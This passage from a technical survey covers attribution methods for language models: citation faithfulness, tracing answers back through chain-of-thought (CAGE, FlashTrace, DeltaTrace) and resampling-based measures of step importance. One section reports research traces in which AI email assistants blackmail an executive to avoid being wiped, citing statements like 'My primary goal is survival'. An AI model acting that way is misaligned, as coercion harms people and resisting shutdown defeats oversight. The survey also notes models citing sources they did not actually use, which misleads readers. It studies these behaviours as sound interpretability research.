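Even this comparison detects what a model can produce from memory more than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. Flagging all 220 would mostly flag sound citations. At best, 45% of the flags were correct.

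### The components that trigger a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to cite. They used activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run into another to see which ones change the model's behaviour. Both runs in a pair asked the same question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" One included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other included a random fact of the same form. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

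After the answer, the model could write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. The researchers measured the bracket's logit minus the full stop's. Suppose this difference is 3 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's output from the first run into the second raises the difference from −2 to 0, that component restores 40% of the gap.

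No single component controlled whether the model cited. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model cites only when several conditions are met.

One of these conditions is a shallow cue, a name that appears in both the document and the question. Copying the internal numbers at the word "Uganda" in the question between the two runs was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both. The numbers at that word evidently depended on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the numbers at the answer, "Kampala", should have been among the strongest influences on the citation, but they were not. Van Dort and Heuss therefore suggest that citing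 runs in parallel with answering.

The prompts may exaggerate the importance of matching names, because the irrelevant documents were random facts and a matching name was therefore a good sign of relevance. A document about Uganda that did not mention its capital would be a harder test. The study also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so it cannot show that the two processes are separate. It covered one model and mostly prompts with a single document. Still, relying on matching names fits the planting experiments, in which a few copied words were enough to attract a citation.

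The researchers could also change how readily the model cites. Scaling the outputs of components that promote citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and scaling the outputs of components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents each, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. Changing how often the model cites does not ensure that it cites what it used.

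### Rewarding citations that matter to the answer

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a model to cite using the effect of removing text as the reward. For a statement $r$, a context $C$ and a set of cited sentences $E$, they add two scores:

$$\underbrace{\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{necessity}} + \underbrace{\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)}_{\text{sufficiency}} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

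These scores are the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics from the removal tests, computed from log-probabilities, with the sign of sufficiency reversed so that higher is better for both. If the log-probability of a statement is −1 with the full context, −6 without the cited sentences and −1.5 with only those sentences, comprehensiveness is 5, sufficiency is −0.5, and the reward is their sum, 4.5. The full-context term cancels in the sum, so computing the reward takes two runs.

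The reward favours citing every copy of a fact. In the earlier example of two passages that state the same answer, the response had a log-probability of −0.5 with either passage, −0.4 with both and −5.0 with neither. Citing one passage gives a reward of $-0.5 - (-0.5) = 0$, because the response is just as likely with only the other passage. Citing both gives $-0.4 - (-5.0) = 4.6$. When the model already knows the fact, every possible citation gives a reward close to zero, so the reward barely distinguishes between them.

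Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned to cite sentences. For each statement, the model generates ten possible citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. To avoid this extra work when answering, they also trained the model to prefer the winning citations over its original ones, using 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. The winning citations tended to be slightly longer, so they lengthened the losing ones with random nearby sentences. Without this step, the model learned to cite more text instead of better text, and its F1 score on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

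The table shows average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite, five sets of tasks with long documents.

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted to cite | 65.6 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs, with Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| LongCite-8B after preference training | 77.9 |
| Both | 79.1 |

The answers were about as accurate after the training as before. The method also worked without human or commercial citation labels. A model that first learned to cite from ContextCite's output scored 65.7, and SelfCite raised this to 71.5.

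These scores come from GPT-4o, which judged whether the cited sentences support each statement. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding contributive citations improves corroborative ones. It does not test, for instance by planting words or changing facts, whether the model used the sentences it cites.

*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate problem that a marker such as "[2]" gives a model little information beyond its number. The method replaces the marker's embedding with the average embedding of the tokens in document 2. When the model is about to cite, it compares its internal state with these averages and picks the document whose average is closest. Training also strengthens the attention from later words to earlier citations.

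With Llama 3 8B, the average citation F1 on the three ALCE datasets was 53.2, compared with 50.3 for Front, the best earlier method in the comparison. Answer correctness also rose from 20.7 to 24.3 on the benchmark's measure. Without the document averages, citation F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8. An entailment model scored these citations, so the gains again concern whether the cited documents support the answer, rather than whether the model used them. Choosing the document whose content is closest to the sentence could make post-rationalized citations look more convincing, though Yu and colleagues did not test this.

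### When support is enough

Someone who wants to verify a fact needs a passage that supports it. If an assistant states the maximum dose of a medicine and cites the official leaflet, the reader can check it there. It doesn't matter whether the model got the figure from the leaflet or from its training, because the reader now relies on the leaflet. This works only if the reader opens the source, understands it and has reason to trust it. Wallat and colleagues note that documents in law and medicine can be too complex for a simple check.

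A cited source can support an answer even if the model didn't use that source. This matters when, for example, a company may want to know whether its assistant will give the new price after someone updates the price list. If the assistant has been answering from memory, its citations will look correct until the list changes, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Changing a price in a test copy of the list and asking the assistant again would.

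A citation that supports the answer can also mislead when the retrieved passages disagree. A model that already favours one answer may cite the passage that agrees and leave out the one that doesn't. The citation would pass a check that it supports the answer, but the reader would see no sign that the evidence was mixed.

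## Tracing an answer through its reasoning back to the prompt

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so there are 360 seats" and the answer is "360 seats", most attribution methods trace the answer to the end of the reasoning. That is correct, but it doesn't show which sentence of the prompt led to 360.

Pan and colleagues call this problem information absorption. To measure it, they gave Qwen3-8B a RULER task in which it had to follow a chain of variable assignments through filler text. The model answered correctly both with and without reasoning first. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the total attribution score rose from about 80% to over 90%. The ranking of the prompt tokens also got worse. The highest-ranked 10% of prompt tokens contained 26% of the planted assignments without the reasoning and less than 10% with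 it. The test used a single example, so it does not show how large the problem usually is.

Reasoning also makes attribution slow, because most methods explain one output token at a time. A 10-token answer takes 10 attributions, but tracing it back through 5,000 reasoning tokens could take 5,010. Pan and colleagues report that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours to explain a 5,000-token response.

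### Carrying a score back one step

Suppose a prompt has two parts. The first, $p_1$, states that a hall has 12 rows of 30 seats. The second, $p_2$, asks for the size of the hall as a number with a unit. The model reasons "12 × 30 = 360", a step we can call $r$, and answers "360 seats". An attribution method gives these scores:

| Text explained | Score of $p_1$ | Score of $p_2$ | Score of $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
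| Reasoning step $r$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

The answer's direct score for $p_2$ is three times its score for $p_1$, because the answer takes its unit from $p_2$ and its number from the reasoning. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues discarded the baseline methods' scores for reasoning tokens and rescaled the rest. Doing the same here would give $p_1$ 25% and $p_2$ 75%.

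But the reasoning step drew almost entirely on $p_1$. To take this into account, we can divide the 0.8 that the answer draws from $r$ in the same proportions as the step's own scores:

$$p_1:\ 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.77, \qquad p_2:\ 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.23$$

Now $p_1$ ranks first, and the two scores add up to 1. The correction changes the ranking only when the reasoning and the answer draw on different parts of the prompt. If $r$ had drawn 0.25 on $p_1$ and 0.75 on $p_2$, the corrected scores would have been 25% and 75%, the same as before.

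### CAGE: adding up every path

Real reasoning has many steps, and each may depend on several earlier ones. Walker and Ewetz extend the correction to chains of any length with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). It works on top of any attribution method that can explain a single token. The underlying method explains every generated token in turn and gives scores to the prompt and to all the text generated before that token. The results form a table $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the influence of token $j$ on token $i$. CAGE replaces negative entries with zero, divides each row by its sum, and computes the total influence $Y$:

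$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}, \qquad Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $A$ holds the direct influences, $A^2$ the influences that pass through one intermediate token, $A^3$ those that pass through two, and so on. The series ends because each token depends only on earlier ones. In the row for the answer about the hall, the entries for $p_1$ and $p_2$ are 0.05 and 0.15 in $A$, and 0.72 and 0.08 in $A^2$. Since $A^3$ is zero, the totals are again 0.77 and 0.23.

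Each row of $A$ sums to 1, so the prompt's scores for any generated token also sum to 1. To explain several tokens, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$. The paper's formula for explaining one token, read literally, covers only paths with at most one intermediate token, so programmers should use the matrix version.

Walker and Ewetz scored sentences instead of tokens. With leave-one-out as the underlying method, one model run without a given sentence gives the log-probabilities of everything after it. A prompt of 20 sentences and a response of 30 would therefore take about 50 runs, compared with about 20 for scoring the prompt alone.

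They tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five underlying methods. For comparison, they also used each method in the ordinary way, adding up its direct scores for the prompt and ignoring the generated text. One dataset consisted of arithmetic word problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. On this dataset they measured attribution coverage, the share of real sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. In a problem with four real sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a sentence counts if it receives between 12.5% and 37.5%.

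The table shows coverage on these problems and RISE scores on MorehopQA, whose questions combine several facts with a further step such as counting letters. Higher coverage and lower RISE are better. All results are for Qwen3-8B.

| Underlying method | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | RISE, direct | RISE, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.406 | 0.399 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
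| Context length probing | 0.423 | 0.446 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

CAGE improved RISE and its variant MAS in all 120 comparisons across the models and datasets, though some gains were as small as 0.001. It improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. The three losses were small and all involved integrated gradients.

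The two metrics rank the underlying methods differently. On Qwen3-8B, integrated gradients had the best coverage of the five methods, with or without CAGE, but one of the two worst RISE scores. Coverage is also higher when scores are spread evenly. Averaging over many paths tends to even scores out, which may explain some of CAGE's gains in coverage.

In another dataset, the model had to list three facts from a prompt containing nine. In a smaller example with five facts, the model listed the second, third and fifth, and Walker and Ewetz traced the last two back to the prompt. The ordinary method credited facts three and five. CAGE also credited fact two, and Walker and Ewetz suggest that the model was keeping track of what it had already listed. This is plausible, but one picture of the scores is not enough to confirm it.

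### Why CAGE drops negative influence

Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would make the calculation unstable. If a sentence has a negative score for a step, and that step has a negative score for the answer, the product of the two scores is positive, so the sign can flip repeatedly along a chain. Without the division by row sums, scores can also grow at every step. If the raw scores add up to 3 at each of two consecutive steps, the score for a path through both can be as high as 9.

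To check this, they compared CAGE on 100 MorehopQA questions with two altered versions, one that kept the zeros but not the division and one that used the raw table. With leave-one-out on Qwen3-8B, standard CAGE had a RISE score of 0.186 (lower is better), compared with 0.212 and 0.214 for the altered versions. On the larger Qwen3-14B, standard CAGE scored 0.139, while the version without the division scored 0.183, slightly worse than ordinary leave-one-out (0.179).

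The paper concludes that loosening either rule consistently makes the scores worse, but its results for attention times integrated gradients don't show this. On Qwen3-8B, that method did slightly better without the division (0.346 against 0.351). On the 14-billion-parameter model, all three versions scored 0.332.

### FlashTrace: explaining many tokens in one pass

CAGE still needs a row of scores for every generated token or sentence. FlashTrace avoids this by explaining a whole span of tokens at once. Like Information Flow Routes (IFR), it uses the proximity measure, which scores a contribution by how much the output vector would shrink without it. But it adds up the vectors first and applies the measure once, to the sums. For a target span $S$:

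$$Y_S = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, y_i, \qquad Z_{j \to S} = v_j \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $y_i$ is the vector at position $i$, $v_j$ is the vector that source token $j$ supplies through one attention head, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$. The weights $w_i$ all start at 1.

This is fast because $v_j$ depends only on the source. If three answer tokens attend to a source with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the program multiplies $v_j$ once by their sum, 0.6, instead of handling three separate vectors. For a span of $M$ tokens and vectors of length $D$, the work per source falls from about $M \times D$ operations to about $M + D$. With 5,000 tokens and vectors of length 4,096, this takes about 9,000 operations instead of 20 million.

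In practice, the gain was smaller but still large. With a 100-token prompt and 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and IFR more than 38 minutes, making FlashTrace over 130 times faster. The gain depends on the length of the span. On HotpotQA questions with 4,096-token contexts, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP 2.6.

FlashTrace normally stores the attention weights of every layer, but it can save memory by recomputing them one layer at a time. On Qwen3-4B with 2,048 tokens, this reduced peak memory from 35 to 13 gigabytes and made the method 42% slower.

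To trace scores through the reasoning, FlashTrace repeats the calculation. The initial pass explains the answer and gives scores to both the prompt and the reasoning. The next pass explains the reasoning, using the scores of the reasoning tokens as the weights $w_i$, so that tokens with more influence on the answer count for more. The final scores for the prompt are:

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \rho_j \Big)\, w_I^{(k)}$$

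Here $w_I^{(k)}$ holds the prompt's scores in pass $k$, and $\rho_j$ is the share of the score that went to the reasoning in pass $j$. In the hall example, $\rho_0$ is 0.8, and one repetition gives 0.77 and 0.23, the same as CAGE gives.

The two methods differ on longer chains. If half of step $r$'s score had gone to an earlier step, one repetition would leave $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ of the score on the reasoning. FlashTrace drops this remainder, while CAGE follows it back to the prompt. Pan and colleagues used one repetition in their main experiments.

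### How much the repetition adds

The repetition is meant to solve the absorption problem, but it barely changed FlashTrace's results on deletion tests when Pan and colleagues varied the number of repetitions on 100 MorehopQA questions. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

| Repetitions | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

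The FlashTrace paper describes one repetition as a significant improvement, but in the table one metric improves very slightly and the other gets very slightly worse. Even with no repetition, FlashTrace had a better RISE score than IFR (0.146), so its advantage on this dataset seems to come mostly from explaining the answer as a single span. A separate test on HotpotQA supports this. When FlashTrace explained only the last token of the response, its RISE score worsened from 0.033 to 0.214.

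Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with exhaustive rollout, which applies IFR to each reasoning token separately and follows the scores back. Rollout was more accurate, with a RISE score of 0.116 against 0.128 and a MAS of 0.193 against 0.205, but it took 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace took 0.72. For a short chain of reasoning, an analyst could reasonably choose rollout.

FlashTrace's results against IFR were mixed. IFR had the better MAS on six of the ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. FlashTrace had the better RISE on nearly all ten, though often by a small margin. It led most clearly in finding planted evidence. On the four variable-tracking tasks, it recovered 51% to 76% of the planted tokens, while IFR recovered 14% to 25%.

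That lead disappeared in a later test by Liang and colleagues, who ranked only the tokens in the passage and allowed larger selections on the longer chains. FlashTrace recovered 77% on average, even with three repetitions, while IFR and AttnLRP each recovered 79%. Much of FlashTrace's original lead may therefore have come from ranking formatting and question tokens lower than IFR did. That is useful, but it is little evidence of how well a method traces reasoning.

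Adding up vectors before scoring them can also lose information. If a source contributes $(1, 0)$ to one answer token and $(-1, 0)$ to another, the sum is zero and so is the source's score, although it affected both tokens. Pan and colleagues did not see this harm their results, but they report two other weaknesses. When the evidence is spread over many tokens, each gets a small score and important ones can fall out of the top ranks. Formatting and connecting words can also score higher than their meaning justifies. For such cases, they recommend treating the scores as a rough guide to the relevant region.

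### DeltaTrace: explaining a measured difference

CAGE and FlashTrace both begin with the answer and pass its score back through the reasoning. DeltaTrace, a method from Liang and colleagues, normally explains the reasoning and the answer together by attributing the log-probability $F$ of the full response. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with end-of-sequence tokens in place of the prompt tokens under study. If the response's log-probability is −40 with the original prompt and −160 with the masked one, the scores have to add up to the difference of 120 nats.

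Absorption cannot occur here, because the reasoning tokens are the same in both runs and receive no score. A prompt sentence that led the model to write a reasoning step gets credit directly, since that step's probability is part of the target.

To divide the difference, DeltaTrace works backwards through the model as backpropagation does, but replaces each derivative with a secant slope, which is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input between the two runs. This avoids the saturation problem of plain gradients. For example, the derivative of $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ is zero, but the secant slope between a reference of 0 and an input of 2 is 0.5. Multiplying this slope by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

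Attention needs more care because it multiplies weights $P$ by values $V$, and both can change between the runs. DeltaTrace uses the averages of the two runs, $\bar{P}$ and $\bar{V}$:

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. The output rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2. The value's share is $0.5 \times 2 = 1.0$ and the weight's share is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. These shares divide the joint effect equally, which is a convention. Assigning all of it to the weight would make the value's share 0.4 and the weight's share 1.8, with the same total.

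The weight's share then passes back through the softmax. Raising one weight lowers the others, so the rule compares each source's change in raw score, $\Delta z_i$, with an average over all the sources:

$$\Delta p_i = \ell_i \left( \Delta z_i - \frac{\sum_k \ell_k\, \Delta z_k}{\sum_k \ell_k} \right), \qquad \ell_i = \frac{p_{1,i} - p_{0,i}}{\ln p_{1,i} - \ln p_{0,i}}$$

Here $p_{0,i}$ and $p_{1,i}$ are the attention weights in the masked and original runs. For example, if one source's raw score rises by 2.77 and the other's stays the same, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.8 and 0.2. Both values of $\ell$ are 0.433 and the average change is 1.386, so the rule gives the first source $0.433 \times (2.77 - 1.386) = 0.6$, which is exactly the change in its weight. This step lets DeltaTrace credit a phrase such as "the author of the play" for directing attention to a name, which IFR cannot do.

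At the end of the backward pass, each token's score is the change in its embedding multiplied by the slope that has reached it, summed over the embedding's entries:

$$A_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\, \Delta e_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i A_i = F(\text{original}) - F(\text{masked})$$

The scores can be positive or negative, and a user can add them up to score a sentence or a passage. Their exact total is an advantage over CAGE and FlashTrace, whose scores are shares of an abstract quantity. But because the total comes from masking everything at once, a token's score may differ from the effect of removing that token alone.

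### Where DeltaTrace wins and loses

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released. The table gives RISE scores for Qwen3-8B on six of the 13 tasks, with the best score in each row in bold.

| Task | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving two planted numbers | 0.075 | 0.196 | **0.068** | 0.072 |
| Retrieving eight planted numbers | 0.371 | 0.377 | **0.352** | 0.429 |
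| Chain of four variable assignments | 0.102 | 0.324 | 0.110 | **0.101** |
| HotpotQA | 0.074 | 0.155 | 0.033 | **0.028** |
| Competition mathematics | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.349 | **0.232** |
| MorehopQA | 0.146 | 0.286 | 0.128 | **0.070** |

DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 of the 13 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. FlashTrace had a better RISE score than DeltaTrace on the other three tasks, which all asked for several planted numbers. IFR and AttnLRP also scored better than DeltaTrace on RISE when the task asked for eight numbers. IFR had the best MAS score with four numbers, and FlashTrace had the best with eight.

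On the same three tasks, however, DeltaTrace ranked more of the planted text in its top 10% than any other method. With two numbers, for example, it recovered 67%, compared with 46% for FlashTrace and 47% for IFR. Which method is better at these tasks therefore depends on whether the deletion test or the recovery test is used.

On HotpotQA, the researchers counted a question as a success only if a method selected every sentence that supported the answer while selecting at most 30% of the text. AttnLRP succeeded on 87.5% of the 48 questions, DeltaTrace and IFR each succeeded on one fewer (85.4%), and FlashTrace succeeded on 75%.

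They also tested Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with linear attention, a faster variant that keeps a running memory of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. DeltaTrace needed additional rules for this memory. DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on RISE in 9 of the 13 tasks and on MAS in 12. It lost on RISE for all three tasks with several numbers and for the longest variable chain. On HotpotQA, it found all the supporting sentences for 96% of the questions, compared with 58% for FlashTrace.

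DeltaTrace takes two forward runs and one backward pass, however long the response is. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, it needed 11.4 seconds in total and 18.8 gigabytes of memory, while FlashTrace with one repetition needed 12.2 seconds and 21.5 gigabytes. Its extra memory use grows in proportion to text length, because it processes attention in small blocks and never stores all the weights.

### Related tracing methods

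*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) presents FlowTracer, which builds a graph from attention weights and keeps the routes that lead to the answer. The total score entering each intermediate token must equal the total leaving it. The paper uses these scores to decide which tokens to reward in training, and does not claim that attention fully explains a model's reasoning. FlowTracer needs an answer in a specific place in the response, so it does not yet suit open-ended text. According to the paper, the graphs are also likely to be noisier with contexts of 16,000 tokens or more.

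*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that does not need access to the model's internals. It divides the reasoning into units and fits a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how the probability of each unit depends on the units before it. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's scores predicted the effect of altering the text better than the alternatives did. The method also scores single reasoning steps.

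*Tokengeist* applies the same kind of recursion to conversations, passing scores from one turn to an earlier one. Its tracer can use any attribution method that explains a single turn, and the paper tests five. *Tracing the Evidence* extends path tracing to models that read images. It uses a formula much like CAGE's and rescales the scores of image regions so that a user can compare them with word scores.

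### When scores do not pass through

CAGE and FlashTrace assume that influence passes along a chain in fixed proportions. This can go wrong when a reasoning step contains more than one piece of information. Suppose a model reasons, "The train from Leeds arrives at 16:30," taking the city from one prompt sentence and the time from another. If the answer is "16:30", only the second sentence matters. A method that scores whole sentences still passes part of the step's score to the sentence about Leeds, because that sentence helped produce the step. Scoring individual tokens reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the model's representation of one token can also combine information from several places.

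Fixed proportions also cannot account for facts that matter only in combination. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that CAGE simplifies how influence spreads and does not describe the model's actual computation.

CAGE also distorts attribution by making each generated token's scores for earlier text sum to 1, whether that text changed the token's probability greatly or hardly at all. The proportions for a predictable word such as "of" may be mostly noise, but CAGE passes them on like any others. A low score for that word in the rows of later tokens can limit the distortion.

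Dropping negative influence matters most when investigating a mistake. If a prompt warns that the balcony is closed and the model counts its seats anyway, the warning probably made that step less likely. CAGE and FlashTrace don't count opposition to a step, so the warning would look the same as an irrelevant sentence. DeltaTrace would probably give it a negative score, so the developer could see that the warning had some effect but not enough to prevent the mistake.

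All three methods keep the response fixed, including its reasoning. If one sentence were missing from the prompt, the model might reason differently and still reach the same answer. The scores describe how the prompt led to this chain of reasoning, but they cannot show whether the answer depended on that chain. A developer can test this by deleting the highest-scoring sentence and having the model reason again several times.

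When DeltaTrace's target includes both the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning will usually account for most of the score in a response with 500 reasoning tokens and five answer tokens. A prompt sentence that led the model into a failed attempt may then rank above the one that led to the answer. The user can target only the answer, but if the reasoning already contains "360 seats", the answer may be almost as probable with the prompt masked, which leaves little difference to explain.

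### What the deletion tests reward

Most of the evidence for FlashTrace and DeltaTrace comes from RISE and MAS. In both papers, these tests measure the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. A prompt sentence that caused a long digression can therefore count for more than one that determined the answer. Tracing scores back from the answer is meant to distinguish these sentences, but doing so may not improve the score on a test of the whole response. This could explain why FlashTrace's repetitions made so little difference.

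The tests also suit DeltaTrace particularly well because it targets the quantity they measure and masks text with end-of-sequence tokens, as the deletion test in Liang and colleagues' experiments does. The older methods in these comparisons explained only the answer, so a fairer comparison would give every method the same target.

The models and prompts in these experiments were also small. Pan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and their main retrieval and variable-tracking tests had contexts of only 1,024 tokens. On HotpotQA, FlashTrace's RISE score (lower is better) improved from 0.036 to 0.025 when they doubled the context from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, so it showed no sign of failing as prompts grew. Walker and Ewetz tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, but on only 100 examples. None of the three papers tested its method on the much larger models that companies deploy.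 FlashTrace and DeltaTrace also need the model's weights, and CAGE needs at least the probability the model assigns to a fixed response.

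## Measuring which reasoning steps matter

A developer may want to know which step of a model's reasoning decided the answer, for example to find where a solution went wrong. "Decided" can mean several things. In the earlier example of the hall, the model writes "12 × 30 = 360" before it answers. We can ask whether the text it wrote afterwards would have been less probable without this step. We can also ask whether the model would have reached a different answer if it had written something else here and continued from there. A third question is what the step does inside the network, such as which attention heads attend to it. Wei and colleagues treat these as separate levels of causality, and a step can matter a great deal on one level and very little on another.

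### Resampling from a sentence onward

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how each sentence changes the answers a model goes on to reach. For a sentence $S_i$, they had the model finish the solution 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the second case the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in place of $S_i$. Some replacements say the same thing as the original and so reveal little about its effect. The researchers therefore kept only those whose embeddings were less similar to the original than the median. Counterfactual importance is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers:

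$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \text{KL}\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the answer when the sentence stays, $A'$ is the answer when the model replaces it, and $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means that the replacement differs in meaning. Suppose 90% of the continuations that keep a sentence answer "19" and 10% answer "20", while after a sentence with a different meaning the shares are 40% and 60%. The importance is $0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 0.75$. If 60 of the 100 replacements had restated the sentence and led to the same answers as the original, including them would have lowered the importance to about 0.15.

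Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They chose ten competition mathematics questions that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences in which the model planned or expressed uncertainty, including by backtracking, had higher counterfactual importance than those in which it calculated or recalled facts.

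Earlier studies interrupted the model after each step and forced it to answer. When Bogdan and colleagues did this, calculations appeared most important. But forcing an answer can miss a step whose effect comes later. In one of their examples, the question asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 needs only three bits (110). The share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, fell over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply with sentence 13, which suggested converting the number to decimal. Because sentence 13 contains no calculation, forcing an answer at that point does not reveal its role.

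The same samples can also show how one sentence affects later ones. In another solution, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points.

These results come from 20 solutions to ten questions, though an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar patterns on the same questions. The estimates are also noisy. Because KL divergence is never negative, chance differences between two samples give even an irrelevant sentence a small positive score. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates are less reliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence.

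Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, dealt with the noise by counting a step as consequential only if it probably changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. They sampled 50 continuations per step for small Qwen3 models on six sets of mathematics problems. Consequential steps were fairly rare, and a step's wording was a poor guide to whether it was consequential. In one geometry solution, a step about a possible error in the problem setup did not change the chance of reaching the final answer. After a later step about a possible error in the coordinates of point A, that chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

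### When the model repeats a removed idea

Replacing a sentence may have no effect because the model makes the same point a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure this with a resilience score. They resample from the sentence's position and, if a similar sentence appears in the new continuation, resample again from there. The score is the number of rounds until no similar sentence appears. They then recompute the sentence's importance from the continuations in which the idea never returns.

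Macar and colleagues' main test used a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They collected 20 reasoning traces ending in blackmail from each of four models. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence, but on the new measure, planning sentences scored highest. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. The researchers conclude that these statements probably did not drive the blackmail, but they do not rule out a self-preservation motive that doesn't appear in the text.

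The result for planning sentences is less informative. Many of these sentences state the plan to blackmail, and a continuation in which that plan never appears is unlikely to end in blackmail. For these sentences, the new measure is therefore close to a test of whether the model blackmails without planning to.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether inserting a sentence, such as an expression of doubt, would deter the model from blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point in the reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Studies that edit reasoning by hand may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters. The pattern was less clear in mathematics, where handwritten insertions changed the model's immediate plan in 65% of cases and the model's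 own sentences did so in 55%.

An influence can also be spread across so many steps that no single one scores highly. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer but the reasoning never mentioned the hint. They copied each trace into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences, with no jump at any one sentence.

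### Attention to a step

Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences, and that the heads with the most concentrated attention tend to focus on the same ones. Switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, chosen for this concentration, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off the same number of other heads cut it to 37%. The difference was significant, but it required switching off over a quarter of the heads. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets, regardless of its importance.

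Another experiment blocked all attention to one sentence, with the text fixed, and measured how the predicted probabilities changed in each later sentence. This intervenes inside the network, but it measures how a step affects the text that followed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Receiver-head scores had a similar correlation with resampling, 0.22.

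The choice of measure and model also changes which kinds of step seem to matter:

| Study | Measure | Kinds of step that scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | Forced answers | Calculations |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Counterfactual importance | Plans, uncertainty |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Receiver heads | Plans, uncertainty, self-checks |
| Du and colleagues | Consequential steps in correct answers, with thinking mode on | Calculations, uncertainty |

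### AttriCoT: scoring every pair of steps

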